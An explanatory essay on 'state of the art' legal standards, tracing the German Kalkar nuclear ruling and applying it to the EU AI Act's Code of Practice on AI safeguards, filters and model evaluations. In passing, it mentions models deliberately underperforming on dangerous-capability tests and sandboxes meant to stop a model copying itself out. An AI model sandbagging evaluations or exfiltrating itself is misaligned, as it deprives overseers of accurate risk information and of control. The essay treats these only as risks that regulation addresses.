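# "State of the art" and industry best-practice clauses as moving standards for AI safeguards

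## What does a "state of the art" clause ask for?

"State of the art" clauses in laws, codes and contracts measure a duty by current technical knowledge or practice, without prescribing a technique. German statutes on machinery, air pollution and nuclear plants used similar wording by the 1970s, and the European Union now applies it to artificial intelligence. Clauses that refer to "industry best practice" work similarly. Both kinds are moving standards, meaning legal requirements whose content changes with technical knowledge or industry practice even when the text stays the same.

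Suppose a law requires AI developers to use safeguards that match the state of the art. A company releases a model with a filter that blocks requests for help in making weapons, and no published filter works better. A year later, a university group publishes one that catches twice as many dangerous requests at the same running cost. The company may now be in breach, even though the law has not changed and its filter works as well as it did at release. That depends on whether one paper is enough to shift the state of the art or other firms must first adopt the method, and on whether the company has a week to switch or until its next model. The phrase "state of the art" alone does not settle either question.

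### Three ways to write the duty

The legislature could have avoided these doubts by naming the safeguard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable AI systems, gives the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour. A company can read such a rule and know what to do, and an inspector can check whether the company did it. When a better filter appears the following year, the company's legal duty doesn't change. That suits the company, but the law keeps requiring the old technique until the legislature amends it. Schuett and colleagues warn that compliance can meanwhile turn into box-ticking.

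Another option is a performance standard, which requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. In theory, according to *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* in The Regulatory Review, this lets firms pick the cheapest way to reach the result and leaves room for invention. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a US court remarked that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that cars must have lights. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, thinks the remark lacks imagination because infrared equipment might one day do the job more cheaply, and a rule requiring lights would then hinder its adoption.

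A required outcome therefore becomes outdated more slowly than a named device, but it works only if someone can measure the result. Testers can find out in an evening whether a driver sees a pedestrian at fifty metres. It is much harder to find out whether a model would give real help to someone planning a biological attack, because real attackers will try things the testers did not think of. The required level can also become outdated. A law that demands a filter with a 95% catch rate still demands only 95% after filters that catch 99.9% have become cheap. Cary Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* argues that governments should study the pitfalls of these standards as carefully as their theoretical promise.

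A moving standard stays current but gives less certainty. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on the legal economist Louis Kaplow to explain the tradeoff. Precise rules take more work to write, because somebody has to settle their content in advance, while open standards take more work to follow and enforce, because advisers must predict what they demand and enforcers must decide it case by case. Most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed (Montana tried the open version from 1995 to 1998). Dickinson opposes special laws for new technologies and would leave AI largely to the general law of contract and tort. His reason is much the same as that of the defenders of moving standards, that when facts change faster than lawmakers can react, broad wording applied by courts works better than a detailed rule.

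"State of the art" is narrower than "reasonable" because it refers to a body of knowledge or practice outside the law that people can, in principle, examine, though someone still has to do so. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles for the most advanced AI, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up regulators' capacity, and move towards specific rules over time. Two of their stated assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that they are nevertheless better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both can be true, but the less a regulator knows, the less a moving standard requires in practice, because the regulator will tend to accept the company's own account of how good its safeguards are.

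### AI safeguards and the EU's rules

An AI safeguard is a measure that reduces the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and restrict access to the riskier functions. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who had them could run the model without most other protections. The main EU law is the AI Act of 2024, which imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task) and place them on the EU market. The heaviest duties concern systemic risk, which in the Act means large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

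According to Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, the Act's drafters deliberately kept the wording broad, requiring "state-of-the-art" measures so that new developments would not make the law outdated. European standards bodies would normally specify the details, but that takes years, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the concept of general-purpose AI entered the legislative process late, which left the provisions on it thin. The legislature therefore provided for a Code of Practice. Thirteen experts led the drafting over eleven months, more than a thousand participants contributed, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. A provider may show compliance in another way, though Soder and Prović expect this to attract closer scrutiny. Breaches of the Act can cost a company up to 3% of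 its worldwide annual turnover.

The Code's safety and security chapter (hereafter "the Code") specifies what providers must document, when they must assess risk, and what they must report. For safeguards, it requires "state of the art" measures, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but as Soder and Prović observe, it does not describe which measures those are. The drafters set out to make a vague statute concrete, but for safeguards they reused the statute's own phrase.

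The people who produce the evidence also read such words differently from the people who judge it. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for helping regulators learn under the AI Act, describes an engineer who chooses a benchmark and a numerical threshold when asked to "assess robustness". A lawyer who reads the Act's article on robustness thinks about obligations and the state of the art. Typically, the engineer has no training in the legal concepts, and the lawyer cannot tell whether the engineer's test resolves the legal question.

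### The Kalkar decision

The complaint that such wording is too vague to count as law predates AI. Germany's constitutional court addressed it in 1978, in a dispute about a nuclear reactor. Its decision set out three ranked standards that are still useful for reading any such clause.

On 18 December 1972, two ministries of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia granted a first partial permit for the SNR-300, a planned prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A fast breeder produces fuel as it runs by converting uranium-238 around its core into plutonium. A farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site sued to annul the permit in February 1973. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed the suit in October. On appeal, the state's Higher Administrative Court halted the case in August 1977 and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the statute behind the permit was valid.

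*Kalkar Case 1* (1978), decided by the Federal Constitutional Court, concerned section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution against damage necessary in the light of the state of science and technology. The Higher Administrative Court thought parliament had left far too much undecided. Breeder reactors would commit the country to making, transporting and storing plutonium, a poison with a half-life of more than 24,000 years, and the court thought a choice with such consequences for citizens' basic rights belonged to the legislature. The farmer objected that the clause did not specify whether officials should measure the necessary precaution by the likelihood of an accident or by its gravity, and that the administrative courts had already contradicted one another on this point. The federal government replied that parliament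 had neither the expertise to write reactor safety rules into a statute nor a procedure fast enough to keep them up to date.

On 8 August 1978 the judges unanimously upheld the Act. They held that parliament itself had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear power, which it had done, but did not have to settle the engineering details. If later developments undercut the original decision, the constitution might require parliament to reconsider it.

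### Three levels of demand

The judgment sets out three ways in which a statute can tie itself to technical progress. The least demanding is to refer to the *generally recognised rules of technology*, as a German machine-safety act of 1968 did. An authority applying this test only has to establish what most practitioners in the field accept, which it can do by asking them or consulting the norms they work to. But it takes time for most practitioners to accept something new, so the law lags behind the technology.

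Under a *state of the art* clause (in German, *Stand der Technik*), a technique can count before the trade has generally accepted it and before practice has confirmed it. The Federal Constitutional Court cited federal law on air pollution as an example and explained that the phrase moves the legal standard to the front of technical development. An authority therefore cannot rely on what most engineers accept. It must examine their disagreements and decide for itself which measures are necessary, suitable and appropriate.

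The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to the *state of science and technology*. Under this standard, the authority must determine which precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. The Federal Constitutional Court held that if a necessary precaution is not yet technically feasible, the authority must refuse the licence. Unlike the other two standards, this one does not limit the law's requirements to what existing technology can achieve. It is also the hardest for the authority to apply, because the authority may have to take a position in an unresolved scientific controversy.

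The company with the year-old filter would have different duties at each level. Under the generally recognised rules, it could keep its filter until most developers had adopted the new one. Under the state of the art, in the German sense, it would probably have to switch once engineers could show that the new filter works, even if few firms had installed it. Under the state of science and technology, even the new filter might not be enough, because the company could not release the model if research had revealed a danger that no existing filter could contain.

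English translations can obscure these differences. Germany's environment ministry (BMUV) translates the nuclear standard as the "state-of-the-art of science and technology" in the English text of *Constitution and Laws*. In English, "state of the art" can therefore refer to two different German levels, so the phrase alone does not show how much a law demands.

### Why the court accepted open wording

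The Federal Constitutional Court argued that precise wording would have made people less safe. If Parliament had written the safety measures of 1959 into the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed that year, operators could have gone on building to them long after engineers knew better. The court said rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". Wording open to the future gave citizens what the judges called dynamic protection of their fundamental rights, since the required level of protection rises with knowledge. They admitted that this leaves the law somewhat uncertain, but expected the uncertainty to shrink as regulations, administrative practice and court rulings accumulated.

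The judges acknowledged that the difficulty remained. When the legislature uses undefined terms, they wrote, it leaves the administration, and the courts when somebody sues, to define them and make up the "regulatory deficit". They thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. They applied the same reasoning to residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after every precaution. The Act allowed a licence only where the authority could rule out harm for practical purposes, and the graver the possible harm, the smaller the acceptable probability. It did not demand absolute certainty, which no technology could offer.

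The decision left open how closely judges should check the authority's view of the science. The Federal Administrative Court addressed this in 1985, in a case about the planned reactor at Wyhl. It held that courts should not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own, according to a later ruling quoted in *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a statement of claim published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW. In practice, this left the licensing authority to make up most of the deficit.

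In its 2021 decision on climate law, the Federal Constitutional Court limited this argument. It repeated that fixed rules can harm the protection of rights in fields where knowledge keeps changing, but refused to accept this as a reason for parliament not to legislate, because the law there had to set developments in motion rather than keep up with them.

The reasoning also depends on a licensing requirement in nuclear law that the EU's rules for AI lack. An operator at Kalkar could not build until an authority was satisfied, so an unanswered question about the state of science held up the reactor. A provider of a general-purpose model needs no such licence and submits its safety report to the AI Office when it releases the model or, as Soder and Prović note, shortly afterwards. The provider is therefore the first to judge what the state of the art requires, and the model may already be in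 use while others dispute that judgement.

The demands of such a clause depend on whose practice or knowledge counts, who judges whether a company has met the standard, and what makes the standard change. The standard may be based on most firms in a trade, the few most advanced firms, or researchers who sell no products. Courts in negligence cases face a similar question when they decide how much weight to give industry custom. The judge of compliance may be the company itself, a regulator, or a court that hears expert witnesses from both sides years later. The standard might change as soon as a result is published, or only after rivals adopt it or a regulator makes an announcement. It can also fall. If the leading firms drop a safeguard because their customers dislike it, a clause tied to their practice may then require less, while one tied to scientific knowledge would require the same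 as before.

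## What must be state of the art under the EU Code of Practice?

*Article 55* of the AI Act sets the main safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and it mentions the "state of the art" only in the duty to evaluate models. Providers must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The other duties are to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

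The statute therefore applies the moving standard to the tests and imposes only a duty to mitigate risk when it comes to safeguards. A provider could read the article as requiring it to test with the latest methods and then reduce the risk by any means that works. Much of the Code keeps this division between testing a model and protecting the public from it, so the common short description of the Code, that it requires state-of-the-art safeguards, is too simple.

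### Best practice, state of the art and appropriate

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines three terms that determine how much each duty requires. *Best practice* is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. *State of the art* means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A measure is *appropriate* if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or an even more innovative approach.

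Best practice resembles the lowest German level, the generally recognised rules of technology. Both depend on acceptance, but the German test requires it from most practitioners in a field, while under the Code only the companies that build the most advanced models count. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 such providers. They also warned that the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ floating point operations of training computation, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the number of providers also grew, best practice could fall without any company changing its methods, because it would depend on what a larger and less advanced group accepts.

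The Code's "state of the art" is close to the German *Stand der Technik*, since under both a technique can qualify before a trade has accepted it. The word "research" brings the Code's definition somewhat closer to the stricter nuclear standard, because a published result might count before any company has built it into a product. The nuclear standard also bars licensing when a necessary precaution does not yet exist. The Code's definition has no such bar, but the Code's measures on acceptable risk have a similar effect.

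"Appropriate" does not correspond to any one of the German levels. Depending on the risk, a provider might satisfy it with an ordinary method or need one nobody has used before. The Kalkar judges used words similar to "appropriate" to describe what a state of the art clause requires. Under the Code, a provider starts from what is appropriate, and the state of the art is one way of achieving it.

If every leading provider adopts the best known evaluation method, that method becomes best practice. The state of the art, by definition, lies beyond best practice, but there may be nothing better. The sensible reading is that a provider using the best available method complies, but the glossary does not settle the point. Best practice also matters less than its definition suggests, because no measure requires it by name. It matters as a possible way of being appropriate and as the level that the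 state of the art has to exceed.

### Where the Code requires the state of the art

Companies that sign the Code (signatories) commit to the state of the art, or something better, in the following places.

| Provision | What it covers | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | Safety and security framework, and its updates | Writes down how it will assess and mitigate systemic risk |
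| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations | Tests what the model can do and tends to do |
| Measure 3.3 | Risk modelling | Works out the paths by which the model could cause harm |
| Measure 3.4 | Risk estimation | Estimates how probable and how severe the harm is |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation | Brings out the model's full abilities during tests |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests of safeguards | Checks whether the safeguards work, including under attack |
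| Appendix 2.2 | Light benchmarks | Compares a model with an earlier one to claim lighter duties |

Almost everything in the table is a way of finding out about a risk or planning for it, but this can still be demanding, as elicitation shows. A model may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because the testers prompted it clumsily, because its refusal training got in the way, or because it deliberately underperformed. Providers must use techniques that minimize these errors, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it tools and more computing time. They must at least match what the relevant malicious users could get out of the model. The standard therefore depends partly on what attackers can do. If criminals find a better way to draw dangerous answers out of models, a provider's tests have to improve, even if no other provider has changed its own.

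Appendix 3.3 governs how providers test safeguards. They must consider how far a safeguard works as planned, how far people have circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests must be. A provider may therefore be allowed to use an ordinary filter but still have to attack it with the best methods available.

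The framework is a written policy that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards the provider would need at each tier, forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier, and who is responsible for what. The provider must assess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it, and then update it without undue delay. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include serious incidents, changes in how the company develops models, and safeguards that have become less effective, but not a competitor finding a better approach. This part of the standard may therefore change about once a year for many companies.

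### Safeguards need only be appropriate

The phrase "state of the art" does not appear in Measure 5.1, which covers *safety mitigations*, the Code's term for safeguards other than protection against theft. Providers must implement appropriate safeguards, which at a minimum means safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. This includes jailbreaking, where users word requests to get around the safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, where someone trains the model further to remove them. Providers must also consider how they release the model, since a filter on a company's own servers does not protect copies that people run on their own computers. The measure lists eight optional examples of safeguards, from cleaning the training data to opening access in stages.

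Under recital (a), in the Code's introductory part, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. It is debatable how much this adds, because a recital guides interpretation, while the commitments themselves are in the measures. A provider with an older filter could also argue that "often" leaves room for less in some cases. The AI Office could answer that the recital contains only one exception, and that under recital (i) signatories must interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. On that view, the state of the art is the normal requirement for safeguards too, and a provider needs a good reason to use anything less. This is probably the better reading for the gravest risks, because otherwise the strict wording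 of the exception would have very little effect.

The exception seems to have originated in a provision about testing. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) let a provider skip elaborate evaluations once a simple but rigorous one had conclusively ruled out a given level of risk. This makes sense for tests, since a short set of questions can show that a model knows too little chemistry to help anybody make a weapon. The final Code extends the exception to every kind of measure, but it suits safeguards poorly because a filter reduces the number of dangerous answers and can hardly ever conclusively rule them out. A company that prefers a less advanced filter will usually have to rely on the word "often" or show that its model could not do the harm even without the filter.

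Under recital (f), a safeguard can advance the state of the art without being stronger than existing ones. The recital includes methods that target a risk precisely, such as blocking help with biological weapons without blocking useful biomedical work, and methods that are at least as safe as existing ones and more efficient. A new filter that catches as many dangerous requests as existing filters might therefore advance the state of the art by refusing fewer requests from legitimate biologists.

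### Protection against theft

For security, Samwald and colleagues relied mainly on a list of measures. Each provider first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it means to withstand, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who have attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Appendix 4 then lists the measures, which include multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

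This is closer to a detailed rule combined with a performance standard than to a moving standard. An inspector can check whether a company encrypts its weights without knowing what its rivals do. But the list can become outdated, as the Kalkar judges feared reactor rules would. The drafters left some room for change by requiring the security goal to take account of the model's current and expected capabilities, so a more capable model may need protection from stronger attackers.

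The security commitment has a large exemption for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. As downloadable models improve, more closed models become exempt, so technical progress reduces what providers have to do. A company might have to guard its model closely at release and have no security duty under the Code a year later, even though neither the model nor the company's defences had changed. The AI Act has no matching exemption from its requirement of adequate cybersecurity, so the Code in effect treats these models' protection as adequate even if it falls short of the security measures the Code lists.

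### Acceptable risk

A provider may have to keep its model off the market even if it matches every rival. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do, and explain how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It may use other criteria for some less central risks. It must leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, for later improvements, and for users who get round the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

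This resembles the nuclear rule on missing precautions. If no existing safeguard makes the risk acceptable, the provider may not release the model, however advanced its safeguards are. At Kalkar, though, a public authority applied the test, whereas a provider under the Code writes its own criteria and applies them to its own model. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have put the tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale comparable across companies. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped the scale because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers differently. Two companies can therefore set different limits of acceptable risk for the same danger, provided that each can justify its choice.

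The acceptability test can also limit what the moving standard requires. Under the third draft, a provider that found a risk acceptable still had to consider whether the remaining risk called for more mitigation, but the final Code has no such step. Once the risk is acceptable with a proper margin, a provider can argue that a better safeguard is not "necessary", and so not part of what "appropriate" means. Recital (a) supports the opposite reading, and the text does not resolve the conflict.

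### Models from before the Code

Appendix 2 lets providers avoid some work by comparing a new model with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it brings no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on state-of-the-art light benchmarks apart from minor increases that do not matter, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

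The provider of such a model need not hire independent external evaluators, offer outside researchers free access for monitoring, or publish summaries. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models. It still has to assess the model and implement appropriate safeguards. But the comparison tests only whether the new model is riskier than the old one, so a provider can release a model with the safeguards of early 2025 and qualify for the lighter treatment, even if much better safeguards have since appeared.

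A note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The equivalent provision in that draft covered only models derived directly from an earlier one, for instance by fine-tuning, and the earlier model had to have gone through the Code's own process. The final version drops the requirement of direct descent and allows earlier models that no one assessed under the Code. This should matter less over time, since a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference only for models that are no more capable, apart from those minor increases.

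### How the wording changed

The two earlier drafts show that a different arrangement was possible.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what fixes the state of the art | For evaluations, the majority of AI safety researchers | Industry consensus or AI Office guidance | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
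| Evaluations | State of the art, with percentage targets | State of the art, without targets | At least state of the art |
| Safeguards | State of the art and proportionate | State of the art and proportionate | Appropriate and sufficiently robust |
| Security | RAND's level SL3 | State of the art, and at least SL3 | Listed measures or equivalents |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined an evaluation method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of what a model can do. Saturated benchmarks, on which many models already score close to the maximum, did not count. The draft proposed that 80% of the evaluations for the highest tier of risk, and 50% of those for lower tiers, should be state of the art. It also proposed that engineers should spend at least 75% as many hours eliciting the most dangerous abilities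 as they spent on the company's largest non-safety project. The drafters later removed these targets, mostly because companies could have met the numbers without achieving the targets' purpose.

The third draft replaced the researchers with "relevant industry consensus" or guidance from the AI Office. If the AI Office had issued no guidance, "state of the art" would have meant something close to the lowest German level, although the name suggests a higher one, because the firms subject to the duty would largely have decided what it required. The final Code uses consensus to define best practice instead, and makes the state of the art a higher standard than best practice. But it no longer requires safeguards to be state of the art.

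The security provisions also changed. Both drafts used SL3, one of the security levels devised by RAND, a US research organisation. The drafters described it as protection against well-resourced attackers below the level of a state. The final text describes these attackers directly and mentions RAND's work only as guidance against which a provider can compare its defences.

The drafts included notes explaining each change, but the final Code does not, so we can only infer why its wording on safeguards is weaker. One possible reason is that Article 55 ties only evaluation tools to the state of the art. Another is that the drafters wrote in the second draft that the field had few established solutions known to work, and it would be odd to require state-of-the-art safeguards if nobody could yet show that they worked.

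### What signing the Code proves

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It says that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance. The listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Commission, signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

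The Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Act gives more weight to European harmonised standards, because a provider that meets one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that use neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet a moving standard, because the Act itself requires evaluation tools that reflect the state of the art.

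The European Commission also says that the chapter outlines "state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a minimum standard of practice. Both descriptions could be right at publication, but the fixed parts of the Code, such as the security list, will increasingly look like a minimum as practice advances. The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate leaves room for such reviews, because the Code remains subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert.

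Measure 10.1 also requires a signatory that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to keep a justification for choosing it, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The signatory need not publish the justification or keep it in one place. Its report to the AI Office must describe all its safeguards, explain how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and state their limitations.

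### An example: a stronger filter appears

A hypothetical signatory offers a capable model through its own servers. The model could give dangerous help with biology, so the company filters requests and answers. In its tests, the filter stops 900 of 1,000 attempts to obtain such help. The company also checks the identity of users who want advanced biology functions, and it has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Its main competitors use much the same filter. A university group then publishes a filter that stops 990 of the same 1,000 attempts, at the same running cost and without refusing more legitimate requests.

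Best practice does not change that day, because it depends on what the providers accept as best. It changes when they come to regard the new filter as better, possibly before any of them has installed it. The state of the art has probably changed already, since the definition refers to the forefront of research. The company could reply that one laboratory result is not yet the forefront of technology, and the glossary does not specify how much confirmation a result needs.

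The company's duty under Measure 5.1 becomes harder to satisfy, but the company does not automatically have to switch to the new filter. The old filter lets through one attempt in ten, so it cannot conclusively rule out the risk, and recital (a) favours the new one for that reason. The company's best argument for keeping the old filter is that, together with the identity checks, it already keeps the risk acceptable. That argument is stronger if the company has measured their combined effect, and weaker if the identity checks exist only as a written policy.

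The provider's finding on acceptable risk stays the same, because the paper did not make the model more dangerous and Measure 4.2 does not require a provider to withdraw a model just because a safer design exists. The security duties don't change either, since the new filter does not prevent theft of the weights. If the framework calls only for "input and output filtering" at this tier of risk, it may not need new wording, although the next yearly assessment would be a natural time to ask whether such a general description is still state of the art.

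The company does need to update its records. If it justified its filter by saying that nothing better was available, that justification is now out of date. The AI Office could ask for the justification at any time, and a short note comparing the two filters and explaining the decision would be much easier to defend than no explanation.

Now suppose that the university group also publishes a new method of attack, which gets past the company's filter 600 times in 1,000. Under the Code, a published attack can force a provider to act sooner than a published defence can. The company's tests of its safeguards must be at least state of the art, and the tests behind its release decision no longer are. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. The measure's examples include material improvements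 in evaluation methods, but not improvements in safeguards. The company must repeat the full assessment, complete its updated report within a reasonable time, and take further measures if it no longer finds the risk acceptable. These could include installing the new filter, restricting the biology functions or withdrawing the model.

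## Who decides what the state of the art is?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code names anyone to decide whether the university's new filter has changed the state of the art. The companies have an advantage in any such argument. Under the Code's definition, best practice is whatever they accept as best. They also hold most of the evidence, because an outside researcher can try a few thousand attacks on a model, while the company that runs it can watch how real users attack it every day. If a company develops a better filter, it can keep the details secret and explain its choice of methods privately to the AI Office.

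The companies may also set the standard too low. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said global competition was so fierce that firms did not seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models (Noovo Info, *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité*, 2026). If she is right, hurried tests would meet a standard based on what the leading firms accept.

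### The argument from "beyond best practice"

In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide what the state of the art is without leaving it to providers. They wrote the policy memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy organisation, after discussing an early version with experts on AI and other high-risk fields in October 2025.

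Eder and colleagues start from the word "beyond" in the Code's definition. If providers' acceptance determined the state of the art as well as best practice, the two levels would be the same and "beyond" would be redundant. They conclude that the state of the art must depend on validation by a wider group that includes scholars, civil society and independent experts. According to a summary under the same title by The Future Society (2026), anyone, including a provider, can advance the forefront if their claim is robust. Peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert judgement could show that it is.

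The first part of the argument is hard to fault, but the wording does not require the conclusion. One could also locate the forefront in the single most advanced company, or leave the AI Office to decide where it lies. The definition favours the wider group because it mentions research and governance as well as technology, and because the drafters dropped the third draft's reference to industry consensus from the final version. The AI Office or a court could therefore adopt the wider reading, but neither has to, and the memo does not bind any provider.

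On this view, the university's filter could become state of the art before any company accepted it. But a published paper would not be enough, because someone independent would also have to confirm the result.

### Three criteria and one filter

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law. The filter from the earlier example, which stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests where the company's own stops 900, shows how they would work. (The Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate", so for a filter the criteria matter mainly through recital (a). They would apply directly to the methods a company uses to test the filter.)

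*Availability* means that providers can feasibly adopt the measure. The university's filter meets this criterion if providers can build it from its published description and run it at the scale of a commercial service. It would fail if it delayed every answer by a minute.

The harder case is a rival company that develops the filter and publishes only its catch rate. The Future Society's summary allows partial disclosure where full publication would create a security problem or make the method less effective. The rival might reveal that its filter reads whole conversations, while older ones read single messages, but withhold its training examples. Other companies might be able to build something similar from that. But the method becomes less available to them as the rival discloses less, and the summary does not specify how much disclosure is enough.

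*Proportionality* means that a measure should sit at the "optimal frontier" of effectiveness and burden. The old filter fails this test because the university's filter stops more requests without costing more. If a third filter stopped 999 requests but tripled the cost, neither it nor the university's filter would be better in every respect. Both would be on the frontier, and the criterion alone would not determine which one a company needs.

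For such cases Eder and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which uncertain or elevated risks justify more demanding measures even at greater cost. That would favour the expensive filter for biological weapons and probably the cheaper one for lesser harms. The Code already reflects some of this reasoning. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the Code's recitals refer to both proportionality and precaution, and that it requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones.

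*Verifiability* means that people other than the provider can check the claim, using documented methods and, where there are tests, reproducible results. The university's filter does not meet this criterion until a second team has tested it. That team needs the 1,000 requests or a comparable set, but the university may not want to publish its requests because some of them get past the filter. If the second team writes its own attacks, it might find that the filter stops only 930 of 1,000. The filter would still be better than the old one, but this result would not support the claim that it stops 99%.

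### From a published result to an official standard

The memo also sets out a procedure. First, the authorities and the experts they consult would monitor risk management for gaps, such as a new kind of attack that existing filters miss. Anyone with a solution could then share evidence for it with the AI Office and, where appropriate, more widely. The AI Office would assess the proposed measure against the three criteria and announce the result. If the claim was contested or important, it could ask for help from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the AI Act.

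To make this work, Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to publish guidance on how to measure effectiveness and to open secure channels for submitting evidence. They also want it to collect regular advice from leading researchers, government AI safety institutes and existing networks of evaluators. The Scientific Panel would gain formal power to give opinions on disputed claims.

The best-known part of such a system would probably be the proposed register of current state-of-the-art measures, which would resemble the official lists of best techniques in environmental law. Access would be tiered, so the public might learn that a certain type of filter exists and roughly how well it performs, while only vetted organisations could read details that would help an attacker.

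### What could go wrong

The procedure relies on companies to volunteer their best methods, but doing so helps their rivals and may raise their own obligations. The AI Office can demand documents, but it could hardly pass one company's trade secrets to another, so even an excellent method might never reach the register if it is secret. Universities and public institutes could reduce the problem by developing and publishing their own methods, as in the filter example, though they usually cannot test them on a company's real traffic.

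The state of the art is also hard to determine because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds, evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world remains limited. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) maps issues that the field must resolve before it can reach a robust consensus, but does not try to solve them. Filters are comparatively easy to evaluate because testers can count what they stop. A risk model that estimates how often a chatbot's advice would enable a real attack is harder to evaluate, since nobody can test the estimate by experiment and a survey of experts may only document their disagreement.

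Under the memo's procedure, the AI Office would decide which side has the stronger case when experts disagree about the state of the art. German authorities have much the same task under a state of the art clause, as the Kalkar decision made clear. The memo's claim that the expert community establishes the state of the art therefore slightly overstates the experts' role. They would supply and test the evidence for the AI Office's decision.

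Companies also want to know what the law requires before they spend money on compliance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) already finds that the Code gives too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. A compliance lawyer can at least watch a handful of competitors when the standard depends on what providers themselves accept, but has to follow a whole research literature if any independently confirmed result can change it.

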